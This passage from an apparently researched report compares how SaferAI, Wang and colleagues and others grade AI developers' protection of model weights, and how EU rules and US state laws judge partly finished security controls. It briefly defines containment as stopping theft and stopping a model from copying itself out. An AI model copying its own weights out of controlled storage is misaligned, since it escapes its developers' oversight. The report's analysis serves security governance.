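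Answering yes-or-no questions still required judgement. Two authors separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. Because the companies earned about half of the available points, the two would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.51, above the minimum of 0.4 in the software trials. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

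The scores for limited access show how fine the distinctions could be. Cohere said that it restricts its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" to authorised employees who need them. It got a 0 because access to cloud infrastructure isn't the same as access to weights. Google got a 1 for giving access only to necessary personnel, but the published justification for that score doesn't mention weights either. The scorers may have seen more in Google's document than they wrote down, but the justification alone doesn't make clear why the two companies received different scores.

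### What a zero can mean

In this study, a 0 means that the researchers' search found no public document that showed the company met the indicator. They may have found nothing at all, or something that fell short. Their notes make it possible to separate the two. Leaving Palantir aside, ten companies got three zeros. The researchers found nothing relevant to any of the three indicators for Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI. For the other seven, they found at least some related material:

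- Meta said it intended to introduce insider-threat detection but gave no evidence that it had done so.
- IBM and Nvidia sold related security services to customers but did not clearly say that they used them for their own models.
- Inflection restricted access to its data and code but did not mention weights.

Meta and Adobe both scored 0 percent, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. A graded scale might have given Meta a few points for its stated intention. The researchers' 480 justifications are more useful than those points would have been, because they explain what was missing, but few people who see the headline figure will read them.

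A company with three zeros may also protect its weights well without saying so publicly. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and it didn't cover weight security. Some companies may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. The researchers respond that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal a little more without weakening their security. This argument is convincing for the simplest disclosures, since an attacker gains very little from learning that a company has an insider-threat programme, but less so for details such as which systems the programme monitors.

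A score of zero for weight protection matters less when a company releases its model weights openly, as Stability AI does, because anyone can download them. Stability AI's zeros are informative only about models it has not released.

A score of 1 may also reflect unfinished work. The researchers justified one such score by writing that Anthropic "is implementing" two-person controls and other measures to protect its weights, which suggests that some of the work was incomplete. The Pentagon's assessors would mark such work NOT MET. The researchers used a binary scale but awarded points for documented efforts, and they did not test whether any control worked. Their results therefore don't show how the companies' actual systems would do on a strict met-or-unmet test.

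### SaferAI's seven grades

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, used a graded scale. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the March 2026 version, overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

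The scorers chose one of seven grades for each criterion:

| Grade | How well the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed excellently and comprehensively |
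| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

The grades are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought the difference between no mention and a brief mention needed more precision than differences in the middle. They also graded phrases such as "we may consider" lower than firm commitments.

### How the frameworks scored on theft

Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean security that prevents people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. One set of criteria covers the target, meaning how secure the weights must be once a model reaches a given level of danger. Another set covers the measures for reaching that target. How precisely the company defines its measures counts for 60 percent of the measures score, and whether it offers proof that they are sufficient counts for 40 percent. Amazon, for example, scored 90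 percent for precision and 50 percent for proof, so its measures score was 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 percent.

| Company | Target described in words | Measures defined | Proof that they are sufficient | Score for measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
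| Nvidia | 25% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer's score on the third criterion, outside verification, could have replaced its score for measures if it was higher, but this never happened. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 25 percent on verification, and no other developer scored above 10 percent. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models that reach its "High" capability level but gives no detail for the "Critical" level above it. Anthropic mentioned planned audits but did not make them mandatory.

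Amazon did best on measures because it described its security systems over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. It also said it uses formal methods, a kind of mathematical checking, on its most important security software. Scoring targets and measures separately reveals a difference between Meta and OpenAI that a single grade for "weight security" would have hidden. Meta described who should have access to its most dangerous models but said little about how it would enforce this. OpenAI listed its measures for the High level in detail but did not say how strong an attacker they should stop.

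G42, a technology company, had the highest score for its target. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own work.

The pass rate for defined measures also depends heavily on the cut-off. If only 100 percent counted as met, all 12 companies would fail. With a cut-off of 75 percent, Amazon and Microsoft would pass. At 50 percent, Anthropic, G42, Nvidia and OpenAI would also pass. Someone who published only the pass rate could report that none of the companies had defined its security measures well enough, or that half had.

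### The limits of grading a policy

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. The first is that a framework may not match what a company does. Some companies may have stronger security than they describe, and others may break their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual evaluation report, although it had committed to sharing such results.

The graders also assessed whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company could precisely define weak security measures.

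The researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent. One researcher first scored containment and two others reviewed those scores, so there is no independent second set from which to calculate a kappa, a measure of agreement between graders. The researchers published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers can challenge individual grades.

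Readers might challenge the 0 that SaferAI gave xAI for its security measures. On SaferAI's scale, 0 means that a framework doesn't mention the subject, but xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", without describing them. That seems closer to the definition of 10 percent, "barely acknowledged". The difference hardly matters for judging xAI, because its sentence contains almost no information. But it shows that a scale with finer steps near zero gives scorers another boundary to disagree about.

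SaferAI also based its scores only on the developers' frameworks, whereas Wang and colleagues searched blog posts, technical reports and other company material. SaferAI had considered all public documents in an earlier assessment, but decided that frameworks were more reliable as formal commitments and that the wider search favoured companies that publish a lot. A developer that describes its weight security in a separate technical paper could therefore get a zero from SaferAI and a point from Wang and colleagues.

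### Why 17 percent and 18 percent are different findings

The two best-known figures from these studies, 17 percent and 18 percent, measure different things. The 17 percent is an average score for weight security alone, while the 18 percent is a median score for everything in a safety framework, including how the company's board oversees risk. The figure most comparable to the 17 percent is SaferAI's average score for containment measures, about 27 percent.

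Even those two averages cover different companies. Wang and colleagues included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which brought their average down. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Wang and colleagues: weight security | Stelling and colleagues: containment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% |
| Cohere | 0% | 19% |
| Google | 33% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |
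| Microsoft | 67% | 49% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% |
| Average | 33% | 36% |

The averages for these eight are close partly by chance. Amazon lost two of three points in the first study because the researchers found nothing about insider threats to its Nova models or about limiting access to their weights, but SaferAI gave it the highest score for the detail in its framework. The percentages also measure different things. A score of 67 percent from Wang's team means a company documented two of three practices. A score of 40 percent from SaferAI is a weighted average of judgements about wording and proof, not the share of practices in place.

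Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before Meta published its framework in February 2025. The rise in Meta's score from 0 to 10 percent could reflect the new framework, the different scale or both, so it isn't evidence that Meta improved its security.

These studies can't show whether grades or met-or-unmet judgments are more accurate, because the researchers asked different questions about different documents. They do suggest that met-or-unmet judgments are useful for quickly checking whether a company has publicly acknowledged a basic practice, while grades are more useful for comparing how specific companies' promises are. An outsider trying to judge how hard it would be to steal the weights is limited much more by the lack of access to the systems than by the choice of scale.

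### A report card without a grade for weight security

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the summer edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

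The index has 37 indicators, and none of their titles refers to weight security. The closest is "Risk Treatment", one of four indicators under "Safety Frameworks". Anthropic got a B- for Safety Frameworks, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades also cover how companies identify risks and who makes decisions about them. The experts each decided how much each indicator counted and graded the area as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much security contributed to Anthropic's B-.

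The index is more informative about whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Those pledges appear in the same kind of policy that SaferAI graded, though they aren't about weight security.

### Translating policies into RAND levels

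AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compares their plans with RAND's security levels (SLs). It concludes that the plans would give powerful future models only SL3 or SL4 protection, which it considers very inadequate. It also expects companies to fall short of their plans. Anthropic is a partial exception because it says it ultimately intends to stop state attackers, but AI Lab Watch doubts the company is on track to do so.

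This method's results are easy to understand, but they depend on one reader's interpretation. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't say which attackers its High security standard should stop. AI Lab Watch says the standard's themes "sound to me like SL2 or slightly better", and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to easily tell whether OpenAI meets it. Such an estimate is a reasonable first impression, but it can't replace an assessment of the controls.

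The estimates are also about plans, so a company that intends to reach SL3 for a future model could have weaker or stronger security now.

### Google DeepMind's "generally aligned"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that reach certain capabilities. The recommendations start with controls "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" and rise to SL4. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind reserves roughly SL4 for the point at which AI can do AI research with hardly any human involvement.

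This wording is a recommendation for when a model becomes capable enough, not a claim that DeepMind has already reached SL2. DeepMind recommends the measures to the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

The word "generally" also allows for missing controls, and RAND doesn't say how many. Even if DeepMind claimed to be at that level, one missing control would not disprove the claim.

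SaferAI gave DeepMind 75 percent for its security target, because DeepMind cites RAND's levels and explains why each one fits the danger, but only 25 percent for defining the measures it would use. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible and no way for outsiders to hold DeepMind to them. The evidence for DeepMind's security level is therefore the wording of its own policy, which does not specify the level DeepMind has reached.

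### Anthropic's claim to have implemented ASL-3

Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is supposed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote its own definition.

The standard has important exclusions. AI Lab Watch lists three groups of attackers that it is not meant to stop:

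- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack
- insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights

RAND's SL3 does not cover the first two groups either, but it covers insiders with real access, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still miss part of what RAND expects at SL3. AI Lab Watch calls the exclusion for insiders "dubious" because it probably applies to many employees and because an outside attacker could break into one of their accounts.

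According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic changed the standard's treatment of insiders a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which required ASL-3 protection, and did not explain why. AI Lab Watch presumes that the company could not meet the old version. Whatever the reason, any met-or-unmet claim is weaker when the company writes the standard itself, because Anthropic could truthfully report that it met ASL-3 after narrowing what ASL-3 required.

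To its credit, Anthropic states the exclusions openly. An outsider can learn more from a claim with listed exceptions than from a phrase such as "industry-leading security". An outsider could also disprove Anthropic's claim by showing that an ordinary criminal group had stolen the weights.

AI Lab Watch's evidence for the claim is Anthropic's own statement. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic 25 percent on proving that its measures are sufficient, because it tests them but had not shown in advance that they would meet the target. They also found that Anthropic described its ASL-3 measures mainly as general outcomes, in less detail than its measures for the lower ASL-2 standard.

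SaferAI's scores apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026, so the scores don't cover the current policy. For the same reason, a statement that Anthropic "meets ASL-3" is incomplete without the version and date of the standard.

### Why a developer can't easily prove its level

AI Lab Watch argues that developers' security is so opaque that a company would have trouble proving its security level even if it wanted to, and that its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

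OpenAI's policy includes a partial remedy, a commitment to periodically publish summaries of the findings and main measurements from its internal and independent security audits. These summaries could give outside graders something better to score than policy wording if they named the controls the auditors tested and the gaps that remained. AI Lab Watch is sceptical because, it says, OpenAI has ignored similar commitments before.

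Developers can also change their security plans in response to competitors. In the versions that AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic and OpenAI both say they might lower their safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI's conditions are that it would first confirm what the other developer had done, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's. Anthropic says it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A grader who had scored either plan would have to score it again after such a change, even if the company had not removed any existing controls.

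## Whether AI laws and audits call for a grade or a verdict

Outside graders have had to rely on what AI developers choose to publish. Governments can make developers write down their security measures and follow them, and Illinois can also make them pay for an audit. The European Union and three American states have adopted rules that cover the protection of model weights. The table shows the status of these rules in early December 2026.

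| Rules | Status | What developers must do about weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but offers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose fines for these developers became available in August 2026 | Meet a security goal that they set themselves |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
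| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year |

None of these rules has a grade such as "partially implemented". A useful test case is a hypothetical developer that has moved 36 of its 40 copies of the weights into controlled storage and left the other four on researchers' servers.

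### The EU Code and its alternatives

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code for the most advanced models. Each developer that signs it sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The developer implements measures to meet the goal, including those in an appendix that pairs each measure with an objective. The table applies three of these pairs to the four stray copies.

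| Objective | Listed measure | Does the developer meet the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Account for all copies of the weights | A secure register of every device and location that stores them | Yes, if the register includes the researchers' servers |
| Prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts when someone copies the weights | No, if those servers lack the controls |
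| Prevent unauthorised access to stored weights | Strong encryption | Only if the four copies also have it |

An assessor can answer yes or no for each objective, much as a NIST assessor does for each determination statement. A practice that looks 90 percent complete overall may meet one objective and miss another.

A developer may replace a listed measure with alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives". For example, it might put the researchers' servers on an isolated network and block all copying from them. The assessor would then judge whether the substitute works and disregard the developer's progress on the original measure.

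The developer may also introduce its security measures in stages, "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This could justify lighter protection for an early model with modest capabilities, but not delaying measures because engineers are busy with other work. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The decision to proceed has to be a verdict, because a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for safeguards that might fail. That decision concerns the overall risk, so the developer could reasonably proceed with an unfinished control if other measures made theft unlikely enough. If the risks are unacceptable, one of the Code's remedies is to keep the model off the market. That would not protect weights already on a poorly defended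 server, so the developer would also have to secure or delete those copies.

For supervision, the Code calls for more detail. Developers send the Commission's AI Office a report on all their security measures, including "the extent to which they align" with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report on model weights. At least once a year they review whether they have followed their own framework, record any lapses and the reasons for them, and write remediation plans if more lapses are likely. They generally update the report on their most capable models every six months. An official could see from successive reports, for example, that the number of uncontrolled copies had fallen from 40 to four.

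### California's fines for broken promises

California's law enforces the promises developers make in their own frameworks but sets no minimum level of protection for weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

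A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court must first decide whether the developer broke its framework, which is a yes-or-no question. The penalty then depends on how severe the violation was.

For the developer with four stray copies, the answer depends on what it promised, as these invented promises show.

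| Promise in the framework | Has the developer kept it? |
|---|---|
| "We keep every copy of our weights in controlled storage" | No |
| "We keep at least 90 percent of copies in controlled storage" | Yes |
| "We will move every copy into controlled storage by 30 June" | Not if the date has passed |
| "We maintain appropriate controls over copies" | Unclear |

A promise to control every copy is the most useful to outsiders but the easiest to break, so the law gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer the vague version. Under that version, California's attorney general, who alone can seek these penalties, would have to prove that leaving four copies on researchers' servers was not "appropriate", and the developer could reply that the researchers needed them.

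Grading wouldn't solve this problem, because an assessor can't call a control 90 percent complete, or even "largely implemented", without knowing what a complete version would include. SaferAI gave companies low scores for how precisely they define their measures, which suggests that many promises would be hard to enforce. The attorney general might argue that a very vague framework doesn't count as a description of the developer's approach, but the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

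METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published sample wording for frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code. A shared template could make companies' promises easier to compare, but they would be easier to check only if companies filled in specifics, such as which copies of the weights a rule covers and when the work must be finished.

California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. If the developer announced that it had secured every copy, the four exceptions could make that statement false. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had searched its network and missed a copy would have a better defence than one that had not searched.

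The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Four uncontrolled copies might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as four, with a maximum of $4 million. Even $4 million would be less than 1 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face these penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum per violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

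Those amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. A theft of weights now generally counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe covered by the law. A thief could take one of the four copies without the developer having to file a report that would alert the state to the unfinished control. Developers that follow the EU Code must report a serious security breach involving stolen weights within five days of learning that their model was involved.

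### New York's similar law

New York's RAISE Act uses "the same core regulatory template" as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So in New York, as in California, the central question for a half-finished control will probably be whether the developer has kept the promises in its framework.

Private citizens can't sue over violations in New York or Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law doesn't explicitly bar such suits, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties. A researcher who finds stray copies of a company's weights would therefore have to persuade a state official to act.

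### "Substantially complied" in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of California's law would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final version only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

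The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. If it hasn't, the auditor explains each deviation and recommends improvements. This is a verdict with some leeway, similar to C2M2's rule that "largely implemented" counts as performed. An auditor could reasonably decide that a developer with a sound framework and 36 controlled copies had substantially complied.

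The penalty rule has no such leeway. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, allows fines for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the same wording as in California. A developer could therefore pass its audit and still have committed a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

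The engrossed bill calls for a description of "material deviations", so auditors will have to decide which deviations are material. Whether an attacker could use a deviation to reach the weights is a better test than the percentage of copies it affects.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. That part of the audit resembles a maturity assessment, but the bill prescribes no grades for it. One auditor might write "adequate" where another would write "needs improvement", which would make companies hard to compare.

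The bill has strong rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The bill is less clear about how far auditors will test security themselves. They can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require them to read documents on site. The bill doesn't expressly require technical tests, such as a search of the network for stray copies. An auditor who only read documents would be more likely to notice a missing policy than a forgotten server.

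Even a thorough audit would mainly show whether a developer had followed its own framework, which might promise only weak protection.

### How regulators in other industries handle unfinished work

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), offers some evidence on what regulators do when a company has met only part of a requirement. It compares American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records and other fields.

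They conclude that companies' own declarations are not enough to ensure compliance. When the Pentagon audited a sample of its contractors in 2019, it found that some lacked multifactor authentication and others managed software flaws poorly. Independent checks can also fail. Some of the scanning tools that test payment companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose sharply.

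When regulators find a gap, they usually let the company correct it, often under a plan with specific steps and deadlines, and save penalties for serious, repeated or wilful failures.

Mitch and colleagues include this approach in a hypothetical federal scheme for AI developers. A developer that failed an inspection would receive a corrective action plan, with perhaps 90 days to fix a moderate problem or 30 days for a critical one. It would discuss its progress with the regulator every month. If it didn't finish the work, it could face a penalty based on the severity and persistence of the failure:

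| Violation | Examples | Suggested penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documentation; late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to implement core security controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic security failures; wilful negligence; compromised sensitive systems | At least $10 million, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million |

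If the scheme required developers to control every copy, the developer with four stray copies would be out of compliance, regardless of the other 36. The regulator would then grade the failure. It might rate the four copies critical and allow 30 days to move them. If the developer had moved only three by then, it would still have failed to complete the plan, but the regulator could consider its progress when deciding on an extension or a penalty.

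The regulator reaches a verdict first and then grades only the failures, which NIST also allows. This is the reverse of C2M2's order. The regulator can still distinguish four stray copies from 40.

But someone could steal the weights within those thirty days, so the plan would also need temporary protection, such as disconnecting the researchers' servers. The regulator could suspend training or deployment after repeated or severe violations, but that wouldn't secure the stray copies.

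The proposed limit on fines could also weaken the scheme. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. A critical violation would immediately bring a company with $500 million in revenue to its $10 million cap, so daily penalties would add nothing. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days of $5 million penalties.

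Some requirements would be hard to judge even with a good inspection system. One standard in the hypothetical scheme requires developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with weights. An inspector can't directly observe whether a developer has achieved this, so the regulator would have to judge whether the developer's security plan was good enough. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. More specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can encourage companies to satisfy each rule without thinking about security as a whole.

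The study is more informative about how regulators behave than about which methods prevent break-ins. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to tell which rules worked best. They also interviewed only 17 people, few of whom were current employees of AI companies.

### What the public will be able to read

Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The engrossed bill lets them remove details to protect their cybersecurity if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. Unfixed gaps in weight protection are likely to be among the first details they remove, so readers may learn little more than that a developer "substantially complied".

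State officials also receive the redacted copy, according to Levi and colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly bill exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes see the full version. The EU's AI Office has better access, because developers must give it unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions.

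The first audit reports under the Illinois law will not appear until 2028. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office will produce annual reports on safety incidents, but it will combine the information and remove companies' names. Outsiders who want to compare how well companies protect their weights will probably have to keep using scores based on company documents, such as the scores from Wang and colleagues and from SaferAI.

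Agreements from 2026 that give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and OpenAI could produce more direct evidence, depending on what the evaluators may examine. The EU Code separates model evaluations, which test what a model can do, from security reviews, which test how well a company protects it. An evaluator with full access to a model might never see a list of the servers that store its weights. Before treating an evaluator's report as evidence about weight security, a reader should check whether the evaluator examined those servers and whether the company could remove findings before publication.
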